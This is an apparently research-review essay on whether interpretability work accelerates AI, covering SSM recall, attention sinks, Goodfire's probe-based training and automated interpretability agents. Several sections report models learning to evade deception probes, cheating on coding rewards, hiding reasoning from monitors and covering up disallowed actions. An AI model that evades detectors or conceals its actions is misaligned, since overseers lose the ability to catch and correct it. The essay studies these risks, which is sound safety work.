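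A researcher could notice that state-space models (SSMs) have bad recall without looking inside a transformer. They could compare the two on ordinary text and find that many of the tokens the SSM gets wrong repeat something from earlier in the text. Fixing this would then be an engineering problem.

Interpretability did provide a reason to take these particular tasks seriously. A new design might fail on many toy tasks, most of which have little to do with language. Olsson and colleagues gave evidence that recall accounts for much of what transformers learn from context, and Fu and colleagues cite this as their reason for choosing the two tasks. That probably saved some effort. But a finding that helped researchers choose between existing tests deserves much less credit for the design than one the design depended on.

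Most clever changes to neural networks stop helping as the networks get larger, so it was once reasonable to dismiss the whole question. Mamba weakened that objection by matching a strong transformer recipe at every size in its scaling tests. However, those tests stopped at about 1.3 billion parameters, and none of the H3, Hyena or Mamba models in these papers had more than 3 billion.

Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*, turned the approach into a general method. They tested each candidate design on six kinds of toy task, which took only minutes of training, and built larger models from the best designs. The tasks included several kinds of recall, selective copying, memorisation and compression. The compression task was based on mechanistic interpretability findings that early layers often gather information from several tokens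 into one, which later layers then unpack.

To test whether results on the toy tasks predicted language model performance, the researchers trained over 500 language models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. Designs that did better on the toy tasks tended to have lower perplexity as language models, especially among designs of the same general kind. The new designs reduced perplexity by up to 20% for the same training compute by combining different kinds of layer and using mixtures of experts. Both techniques already existed.

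This work is the most likely to have a lasting effect on the pace of research, because a test that takes little compute but predicts results that take much more could speed up the search for every later design. Some of the ideas for the tests came from interpretability research, but the tests measure only performance, so a developer could use all six without examining a model's internals.

### Why some of the designs fail at recall

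Arora and colleagues did look inside these models, and what they found is awkward for H3. They trained small models on a harder version of associative recall, with 32 pairs to remember and a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. The original version used sequences of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 10. For each design, the table shows the highest average probability that any of the tuned models gave to the correct answer:

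| Design | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Attention | 100% |
| Based, a hybrid of short convolutions and simplified attention | 98.9% |
| Mamba | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 85.3% |
| Hyena | 29.9% |
| H3 | 1.8% |

H3's designers built it specifically for associative recall, but it had learned almost nothing. Its original score of 99.8% didn't reveal this because the test was so easy that a model could pass with only a partial solution. Designing for a toy task carries this risk. A harder test would have exposed the problem without any study of the model's internals.

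To find out how the successful models do it, Arora and colleagues changed one key in the list so that the model could no longer answer correctly, then restored the original activations at one position at a time. In the attention models, restoring them at the value brought back the right answer. Those models had therefore stored the link between key and value at the value's position, as an induction head would. In Mamba, restoring them there had no effect, but restoring them at the final query brought back the right answer.

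They traced the difference to the short convolution, which mixes each token with the few before it. This component is much simpler than the selection mechanism, which gets most of the attention in accounts of Mamba. Mamba failed to learn the task when they removed the convolution or reduced its width to one token, and succeeded with a width of two. The convolution links each key with its neighbour, while the SSM only retrieves the answer.

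That could save a designer from removing the convolution as unnecessary. A designer could also learn this by removing it and watching the score drop, which is how researchers show that most components of neural networks are useful. The internal analysis also explains why the score drops, which helps predict when the result will change. When Arora and colleagues used a task whose keys and values need not be adjacent, Mamba could learn without the convolution by using a two-layer method like the transformer's. They didn't use these findings to build a better language model.

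### A redesigned Mamba

Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, note that interpretability research had led to few practical improvements in state-space models. To find out what was holding back one such model, Mamba, they split the parameters of a 130-million-parameter version into simpler components and measured how each layer used them. Layer 20 of 24 stood out, and they concluded that a great deal of information was passing through a small subset of its parameters.

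They tried two remedies. The simpler one was to multiply certain activations in the layer by two or five while the model ran, without retraining. The other was to redesign the architecture and train the new version, Stable-Mamba, from scratch. They tested the models on finding a fact hidden in a longer text (needle in a haystack), answering questions, and judging whether a line connects two points in an image (Pathfinder).

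| Model | Needle in a haystack | Question answering | Pathfinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, 130 million parameters | 84.0 | 66.7 | 60.0 |
| The same model with steering | 92.0 | 76.0 | 74.0 |
| Stable-Mamba, 130 million | 90.0 | 82.0 | 95.0 |
| Mamba, 2.8 billion | 90.4 | 95.0 | 70.0 |
| Stable-Mamba, 2.8 billion | 93.8 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-2 Small, 124 million | 94.0 | 58.0 | 100.0 |

This looks like the most direct route from a finding inside a model to a better model. The gains are large for a change that adds only 256 parameters, and they also appear at 2.8 billion parameters. But it isn't clear that removing the bottleneck produced them. Stable-Mamba makes seven changes at once, including some sparse attention, new gates and different scaling of the connections between layers. Mohan and colleagues didn't have enough compute to test them separately. Several of the changes might improve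 a small Mamba model even if layer 20 had never been a problem.

The steering experiment comes closer to testing the diagnosis, but it has problems too. The researchers amplified 590 of the 768 parts into which they had divided the layer's activations, which is too many to be a narrow bottleneck. On a test of following instructions, steering layer 20 left accuracy unchanged at 72.5%, while steering the neighbouring layers lowered it. This suggests that layer 20 tolerates the change better than other layers do, but it doesn't show that the change helps.

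The tests were also short for models whose main attraction is handling long texts. The first two used about 1,000 tokens, and Pathfinder used only 100. On another benchmark, LongBench v2, the team cut the inputs to 256 tokens, and nearly every model got 100% accuracy, including ones far too small to do well on the full-length version. The much older GPT-2 Small beat the small Stable-Mamba on two of the three tests in the table. Before a developer could rely on the work, someone would need to repeat it with larger models and real long documents, making one change at a time.

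### Attention sinks

In a second line of work, a finding about the inside of models led to software that people can use with existing models, and then to changes in the models themselves. A chatbot stores information about every earlier token, so its memory use keeps growing during a long conversation. To limit this, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, tried keeping only the most recent tokens with Llama-2-13B. The model stopped working as soon as the first tokens of the text were gone, and its perplexity on a long book rose to 5,158.

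Researchers examined the model's attention and found that, beyond the first two layers, it almost always attended heavily to the first token. The token's content didn't seem to matter. When they replaced the first four tokens with line breaks, perplexity was 5.60, compared with 5.40 for the originals.

Their explanation comes from the formula that transformers use to divide up attention. It turns the score *s* of each token into a weight:

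weightᵢ = e^(*s*ᵢ) / Σ e^(*s*ⱼ)

A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so it has to attend to something even when nothing in the text is relevant. Models learn to put the surplus attention on the first tokens, because every later token can see them. Xiao and colleagues called these tokens attention sinks. Removing them forces the surplus onto tokens with real content, which ruins the model's output.

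StreamingLLM fixes this by permanently keeping the first four tokens along with the most recent ones. With this change, existing models worked stably on texts of 4 million tokens without retraining. It was up to 22.2 times as fast as the only other method that worked, which recomputed everything in the recent window for each new token. StreamingLLM lets a model continue for longer but doesn't increase how much text it can use, because anything that leaves the window is still lost.

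Interpretability clearly deserves credit in this case. The failure was puzzling from the outside, but researchers explained it by examining attention inside the model, and the explanation led almost immediately to a fix. Someone might have found the same fix by trial and error, since keeping a few early tokens is a reasonable thing to try, but they wouldn't have known why it worked or how to build a model that didn't need it.

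### Building the remedy into the model

Even so, the first proposal for building in a remedy came before Xiao and colleagues' work. As they acknowledge, people trying to compress models had already noticed the surplus attention, because it goes along with extreme activations that are hard to store in fewer bits. This led Evan Miller to suggest adding 1 to the bottom of the formula:

weightᵢ = e^(*s*ᵢ) / (1 + Σ e^(*s*ⱼ))

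Suppose a head gives three tokens a score of −5 each, meaning that none is relevant. Under the usual formula, each gets a third of the attention. With the extra 1 in the denominator, each gets less than 1%, and the head contributes almost nothing.

Xiao and colleagues tested this on models with 160 million parameters and found that it helped only a little. Adding a special token with learned values to the start of every training example worked better, and the model then needed one token as a sink instead of several.

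In 2025 the idea reached GPT-OSS, a family of models whose weights OpenAI has released. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) traces the models' attention formula to Miller's proposal. GPT-OSS replaces the fixed 1 with a number that each head learns, and *Affine-Scaled Attention* cites reports that this makes training more stable. The remedy may be incomplete, though. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) suggests that GPT-OSS still uses extreme activations on the first token, because the learned number can absorb attention but can't add information.

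This confirms most of the steps from finding to product, but several groups share the credit. The change to the formula came from work on compression, Xiao and colleagues gave the clearest account of why models needed something like it, and OpenAI's engineers built it into a large model. The stated benefit is more stable training. That can be very useful, since a failed run wastes a lot of compute, but it doesn't show how much more capable GPT-OSS became.

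Alibaba's Qwen team tested a different remedy in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They added a gate to each attention head that can reduce the head's output to nearly zero when that output isn't useful. The average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. In a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, perplexity fell from 6.03 to 5.76, and the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 58.8% to 60.8%. The gate increased running time by less than 2%. It also allowed training at higher learning rates that made ordinary models fail, and improved results on long texts by more than 10 points.

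These are the strongest capability results in this line of work, but they came from trial and error, and interpretability mostly explained them afterwards. Qiu and colleagues had noticed that a gate in an earlier design helped, but nobody had isolated why, so they compared more than 30 variants to find where a gate worked best. They then examined the best variants and found that the attention sinks had disappeared.

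Sinks may not be a fault. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found that putting the same attention capacity into fewer, larger heads strengthens sinks and improves perplexity. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), weakening sinks improves performance but removing them makes it worse. Yet *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that models with up to a billion parameters train without sinks if their attention weights don't have to add up to a fixed total. A plausible reading is that models need a way for a head to do nothing, and that a sink is a workable but clumsy one. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, supports this with experiments in which the sink moved away from the first token once researchers gave the model an explicit place to put surplus attention.

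### How large the gains are

No leading laboratory appears to have said publicly that interpretability improved the general capability of a frontier model. The closest case is GPT-OSS, where OpenAI's reported reason was stability. Anthropic's discovery of mismatched languages in the training data for Opus 4.6 helped fix a fault, and attempts to use models' internals to train them to hallucinate less target one kind of behaviour. Companies keep most details of their best models secret, so the lack of public claims doesn't prove that there were no gains. But Anthropic and Goodfire would both have good reasons to publicise a large gain.

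Hyena's result is the easiest to convert into time, because Poli, Massaroli and colleagues stated it in terms of compute. Hyena matched a transformer with 20% less compute, a 1.25-fold gain in efficiency. If efficiency would otherwise triple each year, as in the earlier illustration, that gain equals about two and a half months of progress. This is a one-time gain, and the estimate assumes that the result holds for the largest models and that interpretability deserves all the credit.

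The estimate for the Qwen gate is similar but rests on rougher assumptions. Perplexity fell by 4% in the 15-billion-parameter model, and by less than 1% in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on about nine times as much text. If each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.4, the first gain is worth almost three months and the second about two weeks. StreamingLLM's 22-fold speedup can't be converted into months this way, because it lets people run an existing model on long texts without making the model more capable.

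Doubling the pace of progress would take about five gains of Hyena's size every year. Each would have to remain effective in frontier models and be something engineers would not soon have found anyway. The public record contains perhaps five candidates in total from the four years since H3. Most of the evidence for them comes from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and StreamingLLM is the only one that clearly started with somebody looking inside a model.

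## Using a model's internals to steer its training

The fix for attention sinks came from studying finished models. Goodfire wants to use interpretability during training, and expects this to help both safety and capability. If developers could choose what a model learns from its training data, they could, for example, have it learn mathematics without also learning to flatter users.

### Closing the loop

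Goodfire's February 2026 essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, by its chief scientist Tom McGrath, compares ordinary training to an open-loop control system. A heater on a timer is open-loop because it runs for an hour however warm the room gets, while a thermostat measures the temperature and adjusts. In ordinary training, developers choose their data and rewards, train a model, test it, and try again if they dislike the result. McGrath would rather examine the model's internals during training and correct what it learns from each example, an approach he calls intentional design.

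His example is a model training on text that solves arithmetic problems in the voice of a pirate. Training uses backpropagation, which calculates how each weight should change to lower the loss. Goodfire used an SAE to measure how far an update from this text pushed the model's activations along each feature's direction. The update strengthened features for maths and pirate speech, but also for encouraging language and phrases beginning with "So". A developer could then specify in plain English that the model should learn the maths but not the pirate speech.

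Deleting the pirate part of every update doesn't work, according to McGrath. Talking like a pirate still improves the model's predictions of the training text, so the model learns another way to represent it. Goodfire's slogan for avoiding this is "don't fight backprop". In one of the methods it draws on, researchers steer the activations towards pirate speech during training. Because the steering supplies the unwanted style, the weights have little left to learn about it. When the researchers later stop steering, most of the style should disappear.

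McGrath accepts that ordinary methods could solve the pirate problem, for example by generating the same solutions in plain English. His larger claim is that models could learn from far fewer examples, because a sentence of feedback carries much more information than a single reward. He also thinks this would finally give the field a score worth improving, based on how well its tools make training produce the intended result. He says the techniques can so far shape only fairly simple behaviours, and that features may change meaning as a model learns.

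### Turning a probe into a reward

Goodfire's first demonstration deals with hallucinations, false claims that a model states as fact. Reinforcement learning works well on code, where a program can check the answer in moments, but checking a biography takes a web search for every claim. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, replaced most of that checking with probes on the model's own activations. They used Gemma 3 12B and about 20,000 prompts that ask for long factual answers:

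1. Gemma answered the prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, picked out about 5 million claims and checked them by searching the web.
2. The researchers trained two probes on Gemma's activations, one to find where each claim begins and ends and one to estimate whether it is false.
3. They showed Gemma the claims that Gemini had marked false and let it keep, correct or withdraw each one. Gemini graded the corrections and withdrawals, and the researchers trained a probe to predict the grades for each.
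4. In reinforcement learning, the model answered more prompts. Whenever the probes flagged a claim, it wrote 32 possible responses. The grading probes scored them, and training made responses like the high-scoring ones more likely.

In the last step, the probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the responses. The original Gemma also judged whether each response was readable and specific, so that the model being trained couldn't get a reward for gibberish.

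Computing the rewards with probes for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818, and the researchers estimate that using Gemini instead would have cost $344,064. The smaller figure excludes the cost of the Gemini labels used to train the probes.

A model's activations can reveal a falsehood that the model still goes on to state. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a shorter account of the work, suggests this may happen because the model is unsure whether the task calls for facts or invention, or because earlier training rewarded confident answers.

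### Where the 58% comes from

The headline result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations on 999 test prompts, but most of that reduction depends on keeping the probes running after training. The original Gemma made about 17.5 false claims per answer, out of roughly 64 claims. The trained model alone made 15.8, or 10% fewer. When the system also inserted the model's corrections into the answer as it wrote, the number fell to 9.6, perhaps because the model stopped building on its earlier mistakes. The final count is about 7.4, after subtracting the false claims the model successfully corrected or withdrew and adding the true ones it wrongly took back.

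| System | Reduction in hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Trained model without the probes | 10% |
| Original Gemma with probes and inserted corrections | about 31% |
| Gemma trained to imitate example corrections and withdrawals, with the same system | 39.4% |
| Gemma trained with probe rewards, with the same system | 58% |

Reinforcement learning therefore nearly doubled what the same system achieved with the original model. Prasad and colleagues also checked whether Gemma could rate its own attempts in words. When the original model made a single attempt to deal with a correctly flagged claim, it succeeded about 17% of the time. Choosing among 256 attempts by Gemma's own ratings raised this to 22%, and choosing by the probes raised it to 34%. This is good evidence that the activations held information that Gemma didn't express when asked. But unlike Gemma's ratings, the probes had learned from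 Gemini's grades, so it would be fairer to compare them with a text classifier trained on the same grades.

Training also made the model too ready to retract its claims. When the probes wrongly flagged a true claim, the original Gemma stood by it more than a third of the time, but the trained model almost never did, because keeping a claim earned no reward. About one flag in seven was a false alarm, which limits the harm, but with a less accurate probe the model would retract many true claims.

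Other abilities changed little. Scores on nine of ten standard tests stayed within a point of the original, and the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. The model didn't get its result by making fewer claims. However, the inserted corrections disrupted about 3% of answers. For example, when asked about a legal case, the model wrote halfway through its answer that it had never heard of the case, then kept discussing it and retracting what it had written. The researchers used Gemini's judgements both to train the probes and to measure the outcome, so the method could score well by learning Gemini's mistakes. They checked samples by hand to guard against this.

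### Finding bad lessons before training

Another Goodfire project, *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), used a model's internals to examine training data before training began. The data was Dolci, a public collection of about 260,000 pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Direct preference optimisation trains a model to make the preferred answers more likely. The team ran the pairs through Llama 3.1 8B and used an SAE to look for groups of features that were more active on the preferred answers, which they predicted training would strengthen.

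The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the groups changed (R² = 0.9). Predictions about particular kinds of prompt did worse (R² = 0.58), partly because some kinds make up only about 0.1% of the data.

Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that training on Dolci, a dataset from the non-profit lab Ai2, made models better at general tasks but more willing to help with harmful requests. The paper traces part of this willingness to pairs of answers to harmful requests presented as fiction, where the preferred answer complied and the rejected one refused. Correcting for these pairs reportedly preserved the model's refusals and gave a similar improvement in general ability. Ai2 (2026) has published an approving account of the work, without replicating the experiments.

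The method also found behaviors that nobody would have written a test for. One group of pairs trained models to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. Another trained them to praise people who asked nonsensical physics questions, and a third to add web links that were almost always invented. Goodfire could only partly correct the last two.

One kind of correction changes the reward. In an idealised account of this training, the finished model gives answer *y* to prompt *x* with a probability

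π*(*y*|*x*) ∝ π₀(*y*|*x*) × e^(*r*(*x*,*y*)/β)

Here π₀ is the probability before training, *r* is the reward, and β sets how closely the model must stay to its starting point. If β is 1, an extra point of reward makes an answer about 2.7 (*e*) times as likely relative to the others. Suppose one answer gets that point only because raters like emojis. Researchers can measure the emoji feature's strength, *s*, and use *r* − λ*s* as the reward, choosing λ so that λ*s* cancels the extra point. Training then no longer rewards emojis, but still rewards whatever else the raters liked.

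Bhalla and colleagues tested the corrections on a known fault by altering the answers to 5% of the prompts to mention goblins. The resulting model brought up goblins in about half of its answers. Changing the reward, steering during training and explicitly asking for the trait in the training prompts all greatly reduced such planted traits. Deleting the offending tokens was less reliable for diffuse traits such as overconfidence.

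Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), at Zhejiang University and the National University of Singapore, also try to predict the effects of data. They average the activations that a dataset produces and add the average to a copy of the model that hasn't been trained on that dataset, to see which biases appear. A simpler approach would be to have a language model read the data. Goodfire argues that a language model doing this has to guess what the trained model will learn, but its announcement gives no measured comparison of the two methods. Most language models could spot a harmful request presented as fiction if someone asked them to look for one. The fish example is a better argument for Goodfire's method, because nobody would have asked a language model to look for that.

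### Losing the detector

A model that is rewarded when a lie detector doesn't flag its answers can earn more reward by lying less or by lying in ways the detector misses. In the second case, the model still lies, but developers can no longer rely on the detector to catch it. Many people in AI safety therefore want to use interpretability only to test models, not to train them. LessWrong users call training on interpretability signals "the most forbidden technique". In *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, a commenter argues that the training pressure moves into whatever parts of the model researchers don't understand.

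Goodfire agrees that careless versions fail in this way. The activations of its frozen copy depend only on the text the copy reads, so the model in training can't evade the probe by changing its own activations while writing the same words. It could still learn to write text that evades the probe. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, Goodfire hopes it will be easier for the model to learn to stop hallucinating than to evade detection.

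Neel Nanda makes a more general version of this argument in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals*. Training tends to take the easiest route, so a detector only has to be harder to fool than the desired behaviour is to learn.

This seems to have held for hallucinations. The grading probes identified good corrections equally well from the trained model's activations and from the original model's, and the probe for false claims still worked. But withdrawing a doubtful claim is easy, and fooling a detector brings more reward when the forbidden behaviour is itself rewarded. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a review of this research, describes an experiment by Gupta and Jenner that rewarded models for harmful answers that a probe failed to detect. Some of the models learned to evade the probe.

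*The Obfuscation Atlas* studied a more natural case, a coding task that rewards cheating, and found that training against a deception detector can produce either honesty or evasion. According to the review, honesty became much more likely when researchers penalised the model more heavily for setting off the detector and for drifting from its original behaviour, and this didn't make it worse at the task. The same research found that ordinary reinforcement learning, with no detector in the reward, also made existing deception probes much less accurate, which complicates the case for keeping detectors out of training. A new probe trained on the changed model worked perfectly, so the information was still in the model.

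*No, detached linear probes won't save us* objects that these experiments used very little reinforcement learning. Even if a probe missed a lie only once in 10,000 attempts, long training could find that lie and reinforce it. A commenter replies that the model would then be changing what it writes rather than hiding its thoughts. That is true of Goodfire's setup, but it helps only if somebody can recognise the new lies. Prasad and colleagues trained for only 360 steps and accept that more training might change the result.

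Training a model against an interpretability tool can make that tool unreliable for testing the model later, so McGrath proposes using different tools for training and testing. Training needs tools that take little compute, while a test before release can use slower, more thorough ones. He concedes that many current tools share the same assumptions, so they could fail together. Nanda thinks that a new probe can probably still be trained on a model after it has been trained against a frozen one. But he worries about methods that keep updating the probe during training, since these might leave a model that no probe can read. He also doubts that interpretability is reliable enough yet to serve as the final test. Critics in the comments reply that companies will adopt whatever works unless someone has already shown that it does harm.

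They also disagree about how soon this could happen. Nanda thinks adding internal signals to a leading lab's training software would be a massive pain, while one commenter thinks it would take a few days. In March, Goodfire's Dan Balsam and McGrath acknowledged in The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* (2026) that the techniques are immature and probably shouldn't be used on frontier models yet. Balsam has since told The Cognitive Revolution that people will eventually have to control what models learn in training, though he thinks some ways of doing it are best avoided.

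### A repair or a speedup

So far both projects have fixed specific problems. Gemma makes fewer false claims but is no better at mathematics, and cleaning up Dolci preserved an improvement that ordinary training already provided. To count as a speedup, the approach would have to train a model to the same general ability with less data or compute than well-tuned ordinary training needs. McGrath predicts large savings of this kind, but neither project has shown them.

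Low-cost rewards are the most plausible way for this kind of training to speed up AI progress. Probes might extend reinforcement learning to work that programs can't check. However, Gemma's probes were trained using a stronger model with a search engine. A company training the strongest model has no stronger one to use, so it would have to show that probes trained on questions people can check also work on questions they can't. Saving about $340,000 matters to a start-up, but spending it wouldn't slow down a leading lab.

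Adding probes to the reward has had mixed results on tasks where programs can already check the answer. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* describes a coding task in which penalising the model for setting off a probe eliminated cheating in every run, though a minority of runs showed signs of evasion. This is useful, but it doesn't show that the model learned faster. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* found less benefit in simple arithmetic, where the model's attempts to cheat were mostly low-effort and obvious. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a student project at Stanford, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) used a probe that recognised correct solutions to number puzzles almost perfectly. When they added it to the reward, the model's performance collapsed. Their models were tiny, but the result shows that a probe can be accurate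 and still work very badly as a reward.

Predicting the effects of data could save developers some rounds of training and testing. If these rounds take a quarter of the time needed to produce a new model, and better predictions halve that share, the earlier formula gives an overall speedup of 1 / (0.75 + 0.125), or about 1.14 times. The gain would recur with every model, so it would be more valuable than a single repair. A convincing experiment would train two copies of a large model with the same compute, using internal signals for only one, and compare them on broad tests of ability. The advantage would have to reappear in the next generation of models, and probes that had played no part in the training would have to keep working.

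## Whether interpretability can keep pace with AI, and with AI's help

Interpretability could make AI safer without speeding it up, but only if the tools are ready before people depend on very powerful models. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the field as being in a race with AI. He thought interpretability had a real chance of maturing in time, but only if it moved fast.

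### Amodei's argument

The argument starts from a forecast that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Such systems would be central to the economy and national security, and so autonomous that Amodei considered it "basically unacceptable" for people to be totally ignorant of how they work. The forecast has held up fairly well. Anthropic thinks it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, robotics and AI itself. METR has already found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as they did until late 2025.

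Amodei also argued that interpretability was heading towards an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems in a leading model, such as a tendency to lie, a desire for power or a vulnerability to jailbreaks. Developers would scan a model, retrain it to fix the problems and scan it again. He wrote that he would bet strongly on having this within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. His main evidence was that researchers could now trace a model's thoughts and identify millions of concepts inside it, which nobody could do a year earlier. But he also wrote that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. If so, the 30 million features that Anthropic had found in Claude 3 Sonnet were at most about 3% of the total.

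This part of the argument looks weaker now. The best published scores for circuit tracing have improved only slightly since he wrote, and the interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both moved away from trying to explain whole networks. But a scan doesn't have to explain a whole network. Natural language autoencoders and the J-lens, both from 2026, are diagnostic tools of roughly the kind he had in mind.

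Amodei concluded that people should speed up interpretability. He asked researchers to join the field and governments to make companies disclose how they use it in testing. He also wanted the US to restrict exports of AI chips to China. He thought the restrictions could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could spend part of it waiting for interpretability to improve.

By his dates, the scan would arrive between three and nine years after the geniuses, so even spending a two-year lead entirely on waiting wouldn't be enough. Interpretability would have to progress much faster. But his conclusion doesn't depend on the scan arriving in time, because he thought each advance would make it easier to diagnose problems.

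### The goal for 2027

In the same essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. This goal is close to his description of the scan, which he expected to take at least until 2030, so the 2027 date is better read as an ambition than as a forecast. "By 2027" could mean by the start or the end of that year.

In another essay in January 2026, he wrote that Anthropic could identify tens of millions of features and trace circuits for tasks such as rhyming and reasoning about what other people believe. In principle, this made it possible to detect when a model's output conflicted with what it represented internally as true, even when its behaviour looked fine. He also wrote that AI might be only one or two years from building its own successor, and that commercial competition would make it harder for companies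 to focus on these risks.

Nobody can count all the problems in a real model, so researchers have to use models with planted problems to test whether interpretability can find most of them. The results so far fall well short of that goal. Even with a natural language autoencoder, an AI auditor missed a planted motive at least 85% of the time.

Anthropic set a more modest target in its published safety roadmap. In the May 2026 version, it promised that by 1 October its assessments of Claude would include interpretability findings, and that it would check its methods on intentionally misaligned models. It has largely done the first, as all its recent system cards contain such findings. It has also tested its safety arguments on such models, but admits that it did so less extensively than it had intended. In October it retired the goal while it considers which goals would be most effective.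 The roadmap still has dated goals for security, safeguards and policy, but none for alignment.

The problems have also become harder to detect. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. In April 2025, Amodei wrote that nobody had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in truly real-world situations. Lindsey now lists cyberattacks on real people and systems, and attempts by models to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

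Anthropic will almost certainly not have met the goal when 2027 begins. If Amodei was right that the scan needed five to ten years of work, and the field has kept to that pace since, between 3.4 and 8.4 years of work remain. Finishing by the end of 2027, thirteen months from now, would mean working about three to eight times as fast, and AI is the only plausible source of a speedup that large.

### How an agent investigates a model

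Automated interpretability means having AI systems do the research. An agent can follow much the same cycle as a person:

1. It proposes an explanation, for example that a certain feature represents cats.
2. It finds or writes text that should activate the feature, and similar text that shouldn't.
3. It intervenes by strengthening or removing the feature, and checks whether the model's output changes as expected.
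4. It scores the explanation by how well it predicted the results.
5. It revises the explanation and starts again.

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how the second step can catch a mistake. Claude Opus 5 was looking for a cat feature and found a candidate with an activation of about 33 on sentences about cats. It then tested phrases that contain the letters "cat" but aren't about cats. The activation was 44 on "Copycat killer" and about 25 on "Catalytic converter". Claude concluded that the feature detected the letters, and chose a better one.

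In the first systems, people usually decided which experiments to run and the language model only interpreted the results, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026). In 2023, for example, a group at OpenAI that included Cammarata used one language model to explain the neurons of another. Anthropic labelled features in a similar way, because no team of people could read the examples for 30 million of them.

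Agents now design and run many experiments of their own. Haklay and colleagues built an agent that used its tools 6,382 times in their study, about 14 times for each part of a network it analysed. Agents also wrote Goodfire's neuron descriptions. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) suggests that such systems could recheck whole public collections of features, such as Neuronpedia's, and record the experiments behind each label.

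### How well agents do

Haklay and colleagues gave their agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1, six circuits that people had already explained in published papers. Its explanations often matched the published ones. But a simpler system, which received a fixed set of results and couldn't run its own experiments, did about equally well.

One reason may be that Claude had already learned some of the answers in training. When the researchers asked it about the circuit, described in 2022, that picks the right name in GPT-2 Small, it listed attention heads and their functions from memory. During the study, it never mentioned recognising the circuit. To test whether Claude used the evidence at all, the researchers mixed scrambled values into the results. Accuracy fell substantially only when more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled, so Claude did use the evidence, though perhaps less than its reports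 suggested.

The published answers weren't always right either. One paper had described a head in another model as attending to the previous token. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 examples, the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of them. An agent that gave a more accurate description would have lost marks for disagreeing with the paper.

To avoid both problems, *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) used 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow short programs. One transformer calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. One of its parts marks each x, and another averages the marks. Khan, Kohli and colleagues had the programs, so they knew what every part should do.

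The agents had to give each part one of five role labels. The best agent was right 79% of the time, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common label. The best score for working out the whole task was 83%. Explaining the parts in words was harder, and the best average score was 0.59, where 1 means every description is correct. These circuits had only about two parts on average, so a circuit from a commercial model would be much harder.

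Khan and colleagues found that the stronger models usually proposed sensible explanations but had trouble testing them. They left some tests incomplete, wrote some code that didn't run, and never settled some questions. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded, compared with 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models will probably avoid most of the coding errors, but it is less clear whether they will also design better tests.

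Tan and colleagues tested ten agents on a different task. Each agent was given a concept, such as Portuguese text or earnings reports, and had to find the best matching feature among 131,072 in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for Gemma 2 9B. The best agent scored 92.9 out of 100 for how well its chosen features distinguished text with the concept from text without it, while features chosen by people scored 98.9. For steering the model towards the concept, the best agent scored 31.5 and the features chosen by people scored 57.8.

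The steering comparison is a little unfair to the agents. They could measure activations as often as they liked, but couldn't try steering before they submitted an answer. Some of the human choices came from a public set of features selected for steering. The low score is therefore better evidence of what happens when an agent has to skip the third step of the cycle than of how well it would do that step.

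It is more worrying that the agents sometimes designed the right test and then misread or ignored the result. In one run, Claude Opus 5 chose a feature for Portuguese even though its activation was 3.8 on a Portuguese sentence and 4.5 on the English translation. GLM-5.2 was looking for a feature that responds to descriptions of symptoms. The feature it tested had an activation of about 70 on a medical history that mentioned no symptoms, but GLM-5.2 dismissed this as negligible and submitted the feature anyway.

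Agents that searched more didn't reliably score higher. Kimi K3 had the highest overall score after writing about 39 texts and testing 32 features per task, while Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote 83 texts, tested 67 features and came sixth. But the agents' scores correlated closely with their models' scores on a general capability index (rank correlation 0.8). This is good evidence that interpretability agents will improve as AI does.

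### Labels, concepts and checks

Labelling is the easiest part of interpretability to speed up with AI. If an agent needs ten minutes to label one feature, a single agent would take about 570 years to label 30 million, but 10,000 agents could do it in three weeks because none has to wait for the others.

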